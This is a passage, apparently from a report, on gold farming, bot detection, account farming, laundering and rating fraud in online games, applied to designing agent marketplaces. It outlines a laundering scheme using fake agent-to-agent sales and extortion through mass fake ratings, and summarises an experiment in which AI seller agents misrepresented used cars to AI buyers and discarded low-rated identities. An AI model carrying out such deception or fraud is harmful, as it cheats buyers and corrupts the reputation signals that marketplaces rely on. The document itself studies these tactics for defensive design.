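A ban on selling game currency leaves the business to people willing to break it. Heeks describes gold farms with a few dozen workers each. Some workers kill monsters, some gather materials, and some store the currency in separate accounts. The farm sells the currency through its own website or to a broker, who earns the difference between the buying and selling prices.

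Nobody knows how large the business was. Heeks's best estimate was about 400,000 workers, 85% of them in China, but he also cites an author who put the number at a million and the trade at more than $10 billion a year. The World Bank's infoDev programme, in *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (2011), used surveys of players:

market = paying players × share who buy × yearly spending per buyer

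For China, infoDev estimated 69 million players, a quarter of whom were buyers spending $87.50 each, for a total of about $1.5 billion. Its world total for 2009 was $3.0 billion, about a quarter of what the game companies themselves took in. That total appears to contain a mistake. For Europe, North America and Japan, infoDev lists 30 million players, 22% of them buyers, and spending of $369 each, which multiply to $2.4 billion. The published result is $578 million, which is what the Chinese spending figure would give. Using $369 raises the world total to about $4.9 billion.

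### RuneScape's trade limits

The British company Jagex, which makes the fantasy game RuneScape, tried harder than most to enforce a ban on real-money trading. During 2007 it removed more than 525 billion farmed gold pieces, worth over £1.3 million, according to *How cash can change online games* (Ward, 2008). It then targeted the transfer of gold from sellers to buyers. Because buyers have already paid outside the game, they receive a large sum inside it and give little or nothing in return.

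Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* set out a rule that limited one-sided trades by letting a player gain or lose at most 3,000 gold in value every 15 minutes. Players could still swap an item worth 15,000 for one worth 17,000, but delivering a million gold would have taken more than 83 hours. The rule applied at once to most new accounts, which farmers used to replace banned ones, and to everybody from January 2008. Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* explains that when the rule came into force, the company raised the limit for paying members to as much as 30,000, depending on the quests they had completed.

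Jagex also had to close every other route for passing gold between players. Farmers could drop gold for a customer to pick up, so the game hid dropped items above the limit from everyone else. They could also die while carrying it, so gravestones kept a dead character's belongings out of other players' reach. Jagex had already altered duels, shops and parties for the same reason. It also removed the original Wilderness, an area where players killed each other for loot.

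Honest players could no longer give a friend an expensive present, lend out good armour or pay well above the usual price for something they needed urgently. Jagex offered substitutes, such as a system for sharing loot, and later relaxed the limits between long-standing friends. Engadget's *Runescape cracking down hard on RMT* (2007) quotes the company's warning that it would "not be gaining money or members" from the change.

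Early on, Jagex's chief executive told Ward that complaints about gold farmers were well down and that many bot accounts had disappeared, but he gave no figure for the remaining trade. Mark Gerhard, a later chief executive who posts as Mod MMG, estimated in *Mod MMG on RuneScape Micro-Payments* that Jagex's measures against bots and gold farming had lost the company "millions of players" and tens of millions of dollars. His estimate covers all the measures, so the share due to the trade limits is unknown.

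In December 2010 Jagex asked current and former players whether to bring free trade back to RuneScape. Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote* (2010) warned them that cheating would increase. Jagex's *RuneScape Referendum* reports that more than 1.2 million people voted and 91% were in favour. The limits on trade ended on 1 February 2011.

Later that year, Jagex admitted in *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that the war "is not going in our favour". It then banned 1.5 million accounts in one day. Player activity fell by 60%, according to PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*, which suggests that much of the activity had come from bots. Gerhard wrote in *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions* that the bots were back to their old numbers within a year. Jagex had correctly predicted that removing the limits would bring more bots, though nobody can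 say how many would have come if the limits had stayed.

Gerhard's *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* describes the much narrower rule that Jagex settled on in November 2011. Limits returned only for new free accounts, and buying a subscription removed them permanently. These accounts could receive gifts of any size but were limited in what they could give away. That fits how gold farming works, because a farmer's disposable accounts collect gold and pass it on. The rule also spared nearly all the players who had voted for free trade.

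### Tradable subscriptions

Jagex opened a controlled channel in September 2013 with the bond, an item that stands for a period of membership. Suppose players are willing to pay 5 million gold for one. As Mod MMG (2013), in *An Important Message from Mod MMG*, explains, the exchange works like this:

1. Player A buys a bond from Jagex for $5.
2. A sells the bond to player B for 5 million gold.
3. B redeems it for 14 days of membership, and the bond disappears.

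A ends up with 5 million gold that B had already earned, so the total amount of gold doesn't change. It would have risen by 5 million if Jagex had sold A the gold directly. A bond can also reduce the total, because a player who wants to resell one pays a tax of 10% of its market value, and the game destroys that gold.

Bonds can still affect prices. B might have left the gold in the bank, while A probably bought it to spend, so the same gold changes hands more often. B may also create new gold by playing longer hours to afford the next bond.

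The idea of tradable game time came from EVE Online. Its players had long swapped prepaid game-time codes for ISK, the game's currency. The process was cumbersome, but about 30,000 people used it. In November 2008 EVE's developer introduced PLEX, which turned game time into an item that players could trade on the ordinary market. According to EVE News 24's *PLEX* (2014), an executive called this an "acceptable, necessary evil" if it made illicit currency sellers unnecessary. World of Warcraft followed in 2015 with the WoW Token. Before that, outside sellers had charged about $20 for 15,000 to 20,000 gold, according to *Understanding Currencies in Video Games* (2022). Players can sell each WoW Token for gold only once, which leaves little room for speculators.

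A token limits what illicit sellers can charge. In April 2014 a PLEX cost 719 million ISK, which made the official price of a billion ISK $24.33. The median illicit price was $23.92, and a saving of 41 cents is hardly worth the risk of a ban. The Nosy Gamer's *CCP's War on Illicit RMT* (2014) points out that the company could lower this limit by giving players more reasons to use PLEX. If demand raised the price of a PLEX to a billion ISK, a billion ISK would cost about $17.50.

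Not every seller priced close to the ceiling. The Nosy Gamer (2014) found that over the following summer, the official price fell by 4.2% and the cheapest illicit offer fell by 25.7%, while the median illicit price rose by 3.1%. These are asking prices, so they do not show how much anyone sold. Two years after launching PLEX, CCP wrote in *Raging on* that it had "by no means" stamped out the trade.

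Jagex's Mod Pips reported in *Bonds* that the wealth gold farmers brought into RuneScape fell by 81% in the first week of bonds, and the number of illicit trades fell by 61%. But Jagex had installed a better tool for analysing trades that same week, and it banned tens of thousands of accounts shortly afterwards, so nobody can separate the effect of the bonds from that of the new tool and the bans. A month later, Jagex was still citing the 81% figure, now as evidence of "near total eradication", in a press release reproduced in Ten Ton Hammer's *RuneScape Claims Gold Farming Nearly Eradicated* (2013).

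Better evidence about the long run comes from Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game that also has bonds. Using data from 2021 and 2022, Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva found in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (2022) that a million gold cost about $1.45 through bonds and about 50 cents from illicit sellers. Mod Pips was partly right that bonds need not match the black market on price, since some players evidently pay almost three times as much to stay within the rules. But the lower price also keeps illicit sellers in business. Jagex introduced a 1% tax on trades in December 2021, partly to hurt these sellers, but it had little effect on their prices. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reports that Jagex banned more than 6.2 million accounts in this version in 2026 and that farming bots were still active.

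A token therefore seems to draw buyers away from the illicit trade without ending it. Operators also need to monitor the market for the token itself. In February 2023 EVE Echoes, a mobile version of EVE, suspended 96,000 accounts belonging to bot networks. Other networks rushed to sell their ISK before they were caught, and some speculated in PLEX, which became scarce for ordinary players, according to EVE Echoes' *PLEX Abnormal Price Fluctuations Announcement* (2023).

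### Free exchange in games

For about two decades, Second Life residents have been able to sell its currency, the Linden dollar, for US dollars on an exchange. They can earn Linden dollars by making and selling virtual clothes, furniture and buildings. In *Adventures of the Linden Dollar*, Second Life's founder, Philip Rosedale, puts the total trade at around $10 billion over 20 years.

New Linden dollars enter as weekly stipends and through sales on the exchange. An employee in the finance department decides how much to sell to keep the exchange rate steady. Small fees, such as those for uploading an image, take currency out. Rosedale reports that the rate has stayed within a few percent without reserves, which he credits to the company publishing the money supply and its own sales.

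This method limits a rise in the Linden dollar better than a fall. If the currency rises, the company can print more and sell it. If it falls because people want to leave, a company without reserves can only stop selling, cut stipends or raise fees. Second Life has had enough residents who need Linden dollars to buy things to support the currency, but a new marketplace may not have enough such users. The open exchange also attracted swindles. A "bank" called Ginko Financial promised depositors 60% a year, but withdrawals became difficult, and Linden Lab later restricted such business to actual banks.

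Diablo III's real-money auction house failed for a different reason. It opened in June 2012, and Blizzard closed it on 18 March 2014 because buying good equipment had undermined the point of the game, which was to kill monsters in the hope of finding it. Blizzard closed the auction house that used game gold on the same day, so real money was not the whole problem. This objection to free exchange does not apply to agent marketplaces, because an agent's owner only wants a job done.

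Valve tried to let players trade items for real currency without letting them cash out. Since 2013, players have sold items to each other on its game store, Steam, but the proceeds stay in a Steam balance that can only buy more things there. Outside sites pay sellers in cash and charge fees of 5–7%, against Steam's 15%, according to the games consultancy Naavik (2023). One of them, DMarket, listed items worth $6.2 million, about half as much as Steam's own market.

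That outlet made some items useful to thieves. In Valve's shooter Counter-Strike, players bought keys to open boxes of random equipment. The keys had a fixed price and were easy to resell, so someone with a stolen card could buy them and trade them for cash. In October 2019 Valve said it believed that nearly all the purchased keys being traded or sold came from fraud, and it stopped players from trading newly bought keys. The change kept thieves from reselling new keys while still letting honest players buy keys to use.

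Valve caused a different kind of loss in October 2025. Knives and gloves were among the rarest Counter-Strike items, and some sold for thousands of dollars. An update then let players exchange five items of the next rank down for one knife or pair of gloves. Prices of many knives fell sharply, while owners of the lower-ranked items gained. Price-tracking sites estimated that the total value of Counter-Strike items dropped by well over $1 billion within days. In a closed economy this would have been an ordinary design change, but here it cost some people their savings. An operator whose credits or licences have an outside price should announce such changes early and to everyone at once, and should stop employees from trading on them before the announcement.

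### Choosing for an agent marketplace

An operator whose marketplace takes payment in stablecoins has already chosen free exchange, but it can still decide how freely its own credits circulate and how quickly sellers can withdraw.

RuneScape's trade limits would be hard to copy. Jagex could recognize a one-sided trade because almost every item had a market price. A report that one agent writes for another has no standard price, so an operator can't tell whether a buyer who pays $50 is generous, foolish or disguising a transfer. Jagex's rule for new accounts is easier to apply because it only caps what an account can send until its owner has paid for something or proved who they are.

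A tradable token would work if credits buy something that dollars do not, such as priority in a queue for computing time. One owner could buy a token from the operator, such as a $10 computing voucher, and sell it to another owner for credits. The trade would create no new credits. If dollars buy everything that credits do, nobody needs the voucher.

Tomašev and colleagues would go further and deliberately limit the connection, with people overseeing any exchange between the agents' separate currency and ordinary money. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. People cannot react as fast as automated traders, so the limits have to be in place beforehand.

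One way to build such a barrier is to let agents trade credits at any speed but convert them to dollars only once a day, after a person has reviewed any unusual activity. If conversion happens in the evening, a crash at noon could not drain money from the marketplace before then. The delay might also start a run, with every agent trying to convert its credits in the next batch. The run is harmless if the operator holds a dollar for every credit, because everyone gets paid, but otherwise the delay only postpones the loss.

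One objection is that useful trade would go elsewhere. Steam's sellers left for sites that paid cash, even though they had to find those sites and trust them. An agent can leave far more easily, because paying a seller directly through x402 takes one web request. The sellers with the most customers may well leave first, since they depend least on the marketplace's catalogue.

A barrier can, however, slow a crash without bothering most customers. At the median x402 price of one cent, a limit of $100 a day per owner still allows 10,000 purchases a day. A marketplace can also give sellers a reason to stay, such as escrow. And if every large marketplace had the same limits, nobody would gain by moving between them. But no operator can set limits for the others, so the proposal is aimed more at regulators and groups of companies than at any one marketplace.

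For a single marketplace today, the objection to a separate currency is stronger than the case for one. Agent markets are still too small for a crash to do much harm outside them, while a seller who can't withdraw money has a reason to leave immediately. The balance would change if agents began to handle payrolls or large investments. Until then, the operator can leave ordinary payments open, cap large or sudden withdrawals, and make free credits non-transferable. It should introduce the caps while they can still be generous, because sellers will object less to a tighter version of an existing limit than to a new one during a crisis.

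### Laundering

Money laundering means passing criminal money through other transactions so that it appears to have a lawful source. Criminals have used game currencies to do this. RUSI, a British security institute, recounts a 2019 finding by the security firm Sixgill that criminals used stolen cards to buy V-bucks, the currency of the game Fortnite, and resold them at a discount. Another group automated the process by creating large numbers of Apple accounts with stolen card details and using them to buy items in mobile games.

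An agent marketplace offers a simpler way to launder money. Suppose a thief has $10,000 in stolen stablecoins and controls both a buyer and a seller. The buyer orders 1,000 worthless market reports at $10 each. The marketplace takes a 5% fee, or $500, and the thief keeps $9,500 that looks like business income. Nobody complains, because there is no real customer. The fake orders also raise the marketplace's sales figures, so an operator looking for growth has a reason not to investigate.

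Who has to check for money laundering depends on the country and on who controls the money. In the United States, 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, separates ordinary users of a convertible virtual currency from businesses that issue and redeem it or exchange it for customers. Users don't have to register, but the businesses generally count as money transmitters, which must register, keep records, run an anti-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. Second Life's maker moved its customers' dollar balances to a licensed subsidiary, Tilia, in 2019.

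A marketplace that sells credits and buys them back closely resembles the businesses FinCEN describes, while one that only lists sellers and has buyers pay them directly resembles them less. Escrow and payouts from the marketplace's own wallet fall in between, and an operator should get legal advice before offering either. Holding customers' money lets an operator help them recover from fraud, but it can also bring the operator under financial regulation.

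Other firms in the payment chain do some of the checking. Exchanges usually identify customers who turn stablecoins into bank deposits, and Circle can freeze USDC in a particular wallet. But these firms see only transfers between wallets, so a $10,000 payment for a thousand reports looks like any other. The marketplace can see that the reports are identical, that similar ones sell for ten cents each and that the seller has only one customer. American sanctions law also applies to companies that never hold customers' money, so even a marketplace that is only a catalogue needs to screen the people it does business with.

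## Limiting what one owner can do with many accounts

The operator of an agent marketplace needs to know which accounts have the same owner, and whether that owner gains anything from having so many. It cannot simply ban bots as a game company does, because every participant is a program. An owner can run fifty agents that scan code for paying customers without doing harm, but fifty accounts used to collect newcomers' bonuses, post fake reviews or cast extra votes are harmful even if a person runs each one by hand.

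### What a ban costs a farm

Suppose an account costs $5 to open and earns its owner $0.50 a day, perhaps by collecting free credits and selling them.

profit = daily earnings × days until the ban − cost of opening

The account breaks even after 10 days, so the owner loses money if the operator bans it sooner. If a new account costs $0.05, the operator has only 2.4 hours to ban it before it breaks even.

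Faster detection alone does little when accounts are this cheap. If the operator takes eight days to ban a five-cent account, the owner makes $3.95. If the ban takes four days, the owner still makes $1.95, or 39 times what the account cost. If the operator still takes eight days but raises the cost of opening an account to $5, the owner loses $1 on each one.

A higher entry cost also makes detection more accurate, because staff can study ten days of payments instead of a couple of hours' worth before they decide. The cost is also much higher per day for farms than for honest owners. Someone who keeps one account for a year pays about 1.4 cents a day, while a farm that has to replace each account every eight days pays about 63 cents a day for each one, which is more than the account earns.

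The operator can also confiscate an account's earnings. CCP's *Team Security RMT Update* reports that in three weeks EVE Online's maker permanently banned 1,268 accounts and seized about 4.2 trillion ISK, the game's currency, from illicit sellers and their suppliers, or about 3.3 billion ISK per banned account. If an account loses everything on the day it is banned, its owner has lost money on it, however long it lasted.

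### Purges in EVE Online and RuneScape

CCP spent months in 2009 listing the accounts of ISK sellers and of the automated miners and haulers that supplied them. On 22 June it banned a little over 6,200 paying accounts at once. *Unholy Rage* (GM Grimmi, 2009) reports that the banned accounts were about 2% of active accounts, but server processor time per user fell by about 30%. Bots ran nearly all day, so they probably made up far more than 2% of the users online at any moment.

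Daily trade fell by only about 10%, although the price of one implant, an item that improves a character's attributes, nearly doubled. CCP had suspended some of the accounts for research rather than banning them. When those accounts were reinstated, their owners sold the implants they had stored, and the price dropped sharply. CCP then banned the accounts permanently. An operator that suspends a suspected farm should therefore freeze its stock until the investigation ends.

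GM Grimmi said the aim was to make the sellers' operating costs unsustainable. The purge did not achieve that permanently, since CCP was still banning hundreds of accounts a week in December 2010.

RuneScape had a harder problem because most of its accounts were free. In October 2011 Jagex released an update meant to disable a common type of bot program, which it expected to stop 98% of the bots in the game. Press reports said 1.5 million accounts were banned on the day of the update, but those bans may have taken longer, because Jagex's *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All*, which announced the update beforehand, already mentions more than 1.5 million recent bans.

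Either way, the farms could replace the 1.5 million accounts in one to two weeks, since PC Gamer reports that 100,000 to 200,000 new bot accounts appeared every day. According to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012), 1.35 million of the banned accounts were free and 150,000 were paying, and losing the paying ones cost Jagex $750,000 a month, or $5 per paying account. That monthly price evidently did not keep farmers out when an account earned more than $5.

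Jagex said the bots were back within a year. Later figures are for Old School RuneScape, where Jagex banned 237,923 bots in October 2017 (Jagex, *Protecting Game Integrity*, 2017) and about 7 million in 2023 (PC Gamer, *Old School RuneScape players revolt*). In 2025 it banned 4.29 million accounts. These counts cannot show whether the problem is growing, because they rise both when farms open more accounts and when Jagex gets better at catching them.

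Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) puts the rate of mistaken bans at less than 1%. If that is a share of all bans, nearly 43,000 of the 4.29 million bans could have been mistakes. Jagex processed 89,000 appeals in the last months of 2025 and usually upheld the ban. When it lifted one, the most common reason was that a hijacker had been using the account.

Automatic bans can also hit many innocent users at once. On 27 September 2012, a fault in Jagex's new detection system permanently banned thousands of innocent RuneScape players, with no right of appeal, according to the RuneScape Wiki. An operator can limit the damage from such a fault by capping automatic bans per hour until staff have checked a sample.

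### Detecting bots by their behaviour

Programs used to be detectable by their timing. *Identifying MMORPG Bots* analyses network traffic from the online game Ragnarok Online, where bots sent commands at more regular intervals than people did. A strict version of the test misidentified no human players in the data, while a looser version detected more bots. In an agent marketplace, this test would flag every account because programs run them all.

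Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*, compared how bots and people behaved in 88 days of records from Aion, a Korean fantasy game. Of 49,739 characters, the game's maker had identified 7,702 as bots. About 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000 items a day, whereas people almost never harvested 1,000. Bots also stayed in groups for hours longer and interacted with others in fewer ways.

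Their best classifier labeled 96.1% of characters correctly, but labeling every character human would have been correct for 84.5%. The classifier found 74.2% of the bots, and 95.6% of the characters it flagged were bots. At those rates, it would catch about 5,700 bots in the whole data set, miss 2,000 and flag about 260 characters counted as human. Kang and colleagues suspect that some of the 260 were bots the company had not yet detected, or people who occasionally used a bot.

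False accusations make up a much larger share of flagged accounts when farms are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a marketplace's 100,000 accounts belong to farms. A classifier with the same error rates would flag 742 of them and about 620 of the 99,000 honest accounts, so nearly half of the flagged accounts would be honest. An operator should calculate this share for its own marketplace before letting any detector ban accounts automatically.

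A related method measures how much an account repeats itself. Software counts how often the account does each activity, such as fighting or trading, in successive periods and compares the counts. A bot's counts stay nearly the same, while a person's vary. Lee, Woo and colleagues developed such a measure in *You Are a Game Bot!* and tested it in three games. The measure needs a long record of each account.

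An honest agent that scans code all day repeats itself as much as a farm does, so comparing accounts with one another would be more useful than looking for repetition within each one. If two hundred accounts visit the same sellers in the same order, one owner may control them all. But unrelated owners who use the same agent software may also produce this pattern, so it is a reason to investigate rather than to ban.

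### Following money between accounts

A farm has to pool its gains before it can sell them, even when every participant is a program. *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?* (Woo, Kwon and colleagues, 2011) used a month of trade records to trace farms through transfers for which the sender got nothing back.

*No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018), the fullest study of this kind, analysed about 6 million transactions in the Korean game Lineage. It mapped who sent goods to whom and divided the network into groups that traded mostly among themselves. Some large groups were shaped like stars, with most accounts dealing only with a few central ones. The game's maker had banned 65.6% of the members of these groups for using bots, compared with 10% of the main community of ordinary players. The remaining members of the star groups may have been farmers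 who had escaped a ban or innocent players, so the 65.6% figure does not measure the method's accuracy.

Sellers' accounts took in about $209 a week on average, or $30 a day. At that rate, an account earns back a $5 entry cost in four hours. Entry costs therefore do little to deter sellers' accounts, and staff should investigate those individually. But much of what these accounts sell comes from cheap accounts in the same farm, so entry costs that the farm can't afford for those accounts would leave it with less to sell.

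Lee and colleagues also found accounts linked in long chains. Lineage penalized any character that made more than forty shop trades in a week. Traders who bought low and sold high avoided the penalty by passing all their goods to another character when they reached the limit, then taking them back a week later. Only 10.6% of these accounts had been banned for botting, about the same rate as ordinary players, so a search for bots would have missed most of them.

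Tracing goods between accounts can lead to victims. *Crime Scene Re-investigation (2017)* describes thieves who sent goods from four stolen accounts to a fifth stolen account. Banning every account in the network would have punished five people who had already lost their property.

| Signal | Use in an agent marketplace | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Regular timing and long hours | None | Every agent works this way |
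| Similar behaviour across accounts | Weak | Different owners use the same software |
| Transfers without return | Good, unless the farm disguises them as sales | An owner moves money between its own agents, or a thief empties an account |
| Common funding | Good | Customers withdraw from the same exchange |
| Many accounts opened within minutes | Good | A firm sets up its agents |

Wallets funded from the same source are easier to spot on a public blockchain than such accounts were in most games. If fifty new wallets each receive $2 from one wallet and later send their earnings to one account, they probably have one owner. A farm can hide the shared funding by sending money to each wallet through an exchange, or hide the return transfer by having its accounts buy worthless reports from one another. Both methods take extra work and some fees, which raises the cost of each account.

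Game companies also use sign-up patterns to detect mass-created accounts. CCP's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) describes software that creates hundreds or thousands of EVE Online accounts in a very short time. The accounts cost almost nothing to create, but CCP suspends the vast majority before they can log in and earn anything.

Some operators may prefer a detector whose decisions nobody can interpret. *Show Me Your Account (2019)* describes a neural network trained on characters' financial records and counts it as an advantage that bot developers can't easily work out what triggers detection. But for the same reason, staff may be unable to tell the owner of a banned account which payments led to the ban.

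### Rewards that do not depend on the number of accounts

Before trying to identify owners, an operator can remove the reason for having extra accounts. If a marketplace gives each new account $0.10 in credit, an owner with one account gets $0.10 and an owner with a hundred gets $10. If the marketplace instead gives back 2% of the fees each account pays, an owner who pays $100 in fees gets $2, no matter how many accounts the fees are split across.

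The drawback is that big customers get most of the benefit. Some schemes, such as the equal bidding budgets that Tomašev and colleagues propose, require every user to get the same share. If each user gets 1,000 credits, someone who can pose as fifty users can bid with 50,000. Such a scheme can't work until the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same user.

### Deposits and fees

A deposit can make account farming expensive while costing honest owners little. Suppose the marketplace takes $5 for each account and returns it after 90 days unless the account has broken the rules. At 5% annual interest, an honest owner gives up about six cents. A farm loses $5 for each account the operator bans. But the operator has to find the farm within the 90 days, or the farm gets its money back and can use it to open more accounts.

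Deposits preserve privacy because the operator doesn't need to know anyone's name, but they exclude people with little money and those who only want to try the service. An operator that keeps forfeited deposits profits from banning people, so it would be better to use the money to compensate victims.

An operator that charges a fee doesn't have to judge anybody's conduct, but honest owners don't get their money back. The operator can reduce this loss by turning the fee into non-transferable credit for its own services. A real customer then loses nothing, while a farm gets $5 worth of code scans that it doesn't need and can't sell.

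Neither tool works if the farm pays with someone else's money. GM Grimmi said credit card fraud was part of the ISK sellers' business, so some of EVE's paying accounts may have cost the farmers very little. A marketplace that takes cards should keep a new account's limits low until the payment can no longer be reversed.

### Verified owners and proof of a unique person

The most reliable way to link accounts to their owner is to check a passport or company registration and list all of the owner's agents under that identity. ERC-8004 doesn't do this, and one owner can register any number of agents.

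Several proposals would link agents to their owners. Tomašev and colleagues recommend verifiable credentials, which are digital statements that an issuer signs and anyone can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes that an agent carry a signed credential that identifies the person it acts for and states what it may do. A marketplace could then count agents by owner, and a seller could check that an agent has permission to buy.

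Verification reduces owners' privacy, because the operator or its contractor holds documents that can leak. It also excludes people who lack accepted documents. If verification is mandatory, the marketplace is no longer open, because the operator vets each owner before letting its agents in.

Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described in 2024, are meant to protect privacy better. An issuer checks that each person enrols only once. The person can then prove to a marketplace that they hold a credential without giving their name, and they use a different pseudonym on each site. The marketplace can recognize a banned person who comes back, but it can't learn who they are or track them on other sites.

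Someone still has to check that nobody enrols twice. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, checks this by scanning people's irises. In March 2026 it released AgentKit, which lets an agent show that a verified person is behind it. Spain's data protection authority had ordered World in March 2024 to stop collecting iris scans in the country. People who refuse a scan also need another way to enrol.

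A rule of one credential per owner does not fit a company with two hundred legitimate agents. People can also rent out their credentials. If a farm can rent one for $2, the credential has raised the cost of an account to $2, and the calculation at the start of this section applies again. But a ban lasts, as it would not with a $2 fee, because the lender can't get a second credential and the farm has to find someone new each time.

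### Limits per owner and gradual access

Lineage's chains of traders show that an owner can get around a per-account limit by using several accounts. Limits on withdrawals, free credit or open orders should therefore cover all of an owner's agents together, and so should penalties. When a player breaks EVE Online's rules on one account, CCP bans every account it associates with that player, including those not involved in the violation. That would be harsh on a firm with one faulty agent, so an agent marketplace might instead freeze the owner's withdrawals while it investigates and leave the other agents running.

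Owners need a reason to declare their agents, though SpaceMolt's fleets suggest that many would have nothing to hide. The marketplace could offer those who do a shared balance, a single bill and discounts based on total volume, and hold undeclared accounts to the limits for newcomers.

Limits on new accounts can replace part of the entry cost. If a new account can't withdraw anything for 10 days, and a ban cancels its balance, the operator has 10 days instead of 2.4 hours to catch an account that cost five cents. But honest sellers have to wait too, and farms can open a thousand accounts and leave them idle until the wait is over.

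It is therefore better to raise an account's limits for something it has done than for its age. Jagex's *Protecting Game Integrity* proposed requiring Old School RuneScape players to complete a quest before using box traps, which any new account could use at the time to catch valuable animals. A program can learn to complete the quest, but doing so still takes time on each account. In an agent marketplace, the equivalent might be requiring an account to spend money on the operator's own services. Purchases from other sellers are a poor test, because the buyer and seller may have the same owner.

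An operator can combine these tools and still keep the marketplace open. For example, anyone could join without a deposit or a name, but receive no free credit and withdraw nothing for the first 10 days, then up to $1 a day. A deposit could raise the limit to $20 a day, and only owners who want to withdraw more would have to prove who they are. A farm could still withdraw $1 a day from each anonymous account, so the operator should set that limit according to how many farm accounts it expects to go undetected.

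## Building ratings that are costly to fake

Limits on what one owner can do with many accounts protect the marketplace, but buyers still need a way to tell which of fifty code scanners does good work. Most marketplaces use ratings for this. A rating is informative only if it is harder to fake than to earn, and in two well-known virtual worlds ratings were very easy to fake.

### Ratings in Second Life and The Sims Online

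In Second Life's early years, residents could rate each other's behaviour, appearance and building. *Aviators, Moguls, Fashionistas and Barons* (Ondrejka, 2004), written by an executive at the company that made Second Life, explains that each resident's weekly stipend varied with their reputation. Raters paid a fee once, while the recipient's extra income continued, so friends could profit by rating one another. Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008) describes parties where everyone rated everyone else positively, and gangs that joined forces to lower a victim's score. Some volunteer mentors refused to help newcomers who had not rated them first.

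Nekokami Dragonfly's *Rating system proposal* (2005), a resident's forum post, mentions many complaints about people who had building ratings but had never made even a plywood box. It proposes charging five Linden dollars per rating and accepting ratings only from people who have seen the work. For example, a customer could rate a seller once, after buying something.

Second Life's maker, Linden Lab, instead stopped paying for ratings. The scores still weren't informative, because residents kept spending money to improve their own, as Engadget reports. Linden Lab removed the ratings on 25 April 2007, according to Second Life Wiki's *Release Notes/Second Life Release/1.15* (2007). It said it wanted to reduce the load on its database, though the system's failure was probably also a reason.

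The Sims Online let players mark each other as trustworthy, in green, or untrustworthy, in red. Koster's *Don't Display Negative Karma* quotes Randall Farmer, one of Habitat's makers, and Bryce Glass on how a group called the Sims Mafia exploited the marks. Its members told newcomers to hand over all their money within five minutes, or the whole gang would mark them red. They promised to turn the marks green after payment. Many victims decided the game wasn't worth $10 a month.

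The Lawrence Journal-World's July 2003 report *Getting anti-social with the Sims* supports part of this account. It describes mobs giving a target several "red links" at once, and the group's co-founder admitted to shaking down enemies, but it does not mention demands on newcomers. A commenter on Koster's post thought the gang had far less influence than it imagined, since most players ignored the marks after seeing how easy they were to abuse.

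In both worlds, people could rate strangers they had never dealt with. An agent marketplace with the same rule would invite the same threat. Someone could demand $5 from a seller and, if the seller refused, post fifty ratings of zero from fifty wallets. At the median fee that Xiong and colleagues measured on the blockchain Base, posting fifty ratings in the ERC-8004 registry would cost about 14 cents.

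### Discarded identities

A bad rating works only if it stays with the person who earned it. Boing Boing (2009), summarizing Farmer's essay on The Sims Online, calls it a well-known problem that users abandon accounts with negative feedback. How much they gain depends on the score a new account starts with.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, newcomers start at 0.8 and a new account costs five cents. A cheat whose score has fallen to 0.3 can get back to 0.8 for five cents. Even an honest seller whose score has dropped to 0.7 through bad luck would do better with a new account. Low scores therefore end up on abandoned accounts, where they don't help buyers avoid bad sellers.

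As with farm accounts, discarding identities is profitable if each one earns more than it costs to open. If a cheat gains $2 on each of ten false sales before the score collapses, a five-cent identity leaves $19.95 in profit. A new identity would have to cost $20 to remove that profit, and entry deposits and identity checks help raise the cost. The operator can also give newcomers the lowest score, so that nobody improves their score by starting again. Honest newcomers then have to sell cheaply or in small amounts until they have a record.

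Starting at the bottom does not stop a seller who plans ahead. *Rep systems* (Koster, 2006) points out that people may build up a good reputation in order to use it for one big misdeed. A seller could do 1,000 honest code scans for a cent each, taking in $10, and then accept $500 for a program and deliver nothing. A score should therefore show how much money the seller has handled honestly, so that a record of one-cent sales doesn't reassure someone about to spend $500.

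### A used-car market with false sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested discarded identities in a simulated market for used cars. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all AI models, traded for 50 rounds. In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and could buy at most one car. Only the seller knew the car's true condition. After a purchase, the buyer voted the seller up or down, or abstained. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among the last ten.

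One dishonest owner controlled some of the sellers. These sellers all passed off cars in poor condition, worth $5,000 to a buyer, as better ones, and wrote in different styles so that their listings would not look alike. When one's reputation fell below 0.3, the owner retired that identity and opened a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

With three false sellers, the dishonest owner took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, which made up three-quarters of all sellers, the owner took 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. The buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten per round to six.

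Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputation scores, while false ones stood at 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers did not use this gap consistently. Karten and colleagues then gave buyers more sceptical instructions, which included the usual price range for each condition and a warning that some sellers misrepresent their cars. Buyers were to weigh the description, the reputation and their own past purchases, and to pass if nothing offered good value. With six false sellers and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyers' model, the false sellers' share of revenue fell by about 30%, and trade stayed about the same. Buyers went from heavy losses to almost breaking even.

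An operator could offer buyers such a prompt at almost no cost, but the false sellers still kept about 70% of their share. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the experiment ran each setting only three times. Companies have since released stronger models, which may be warier as buyers or more persuasive as cheats.

A buyer who refused every seller rated below 0.9 would have avoided the false sellers, including the new ones at 0.8. But honest sellers also started at 0.8, so if all buyers had applied that rule from the first round, nobody could have bought a car, and no seller could have earned a better score.

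### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, does not assign newcomers a score, but it lets almost anyone rate them. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026.

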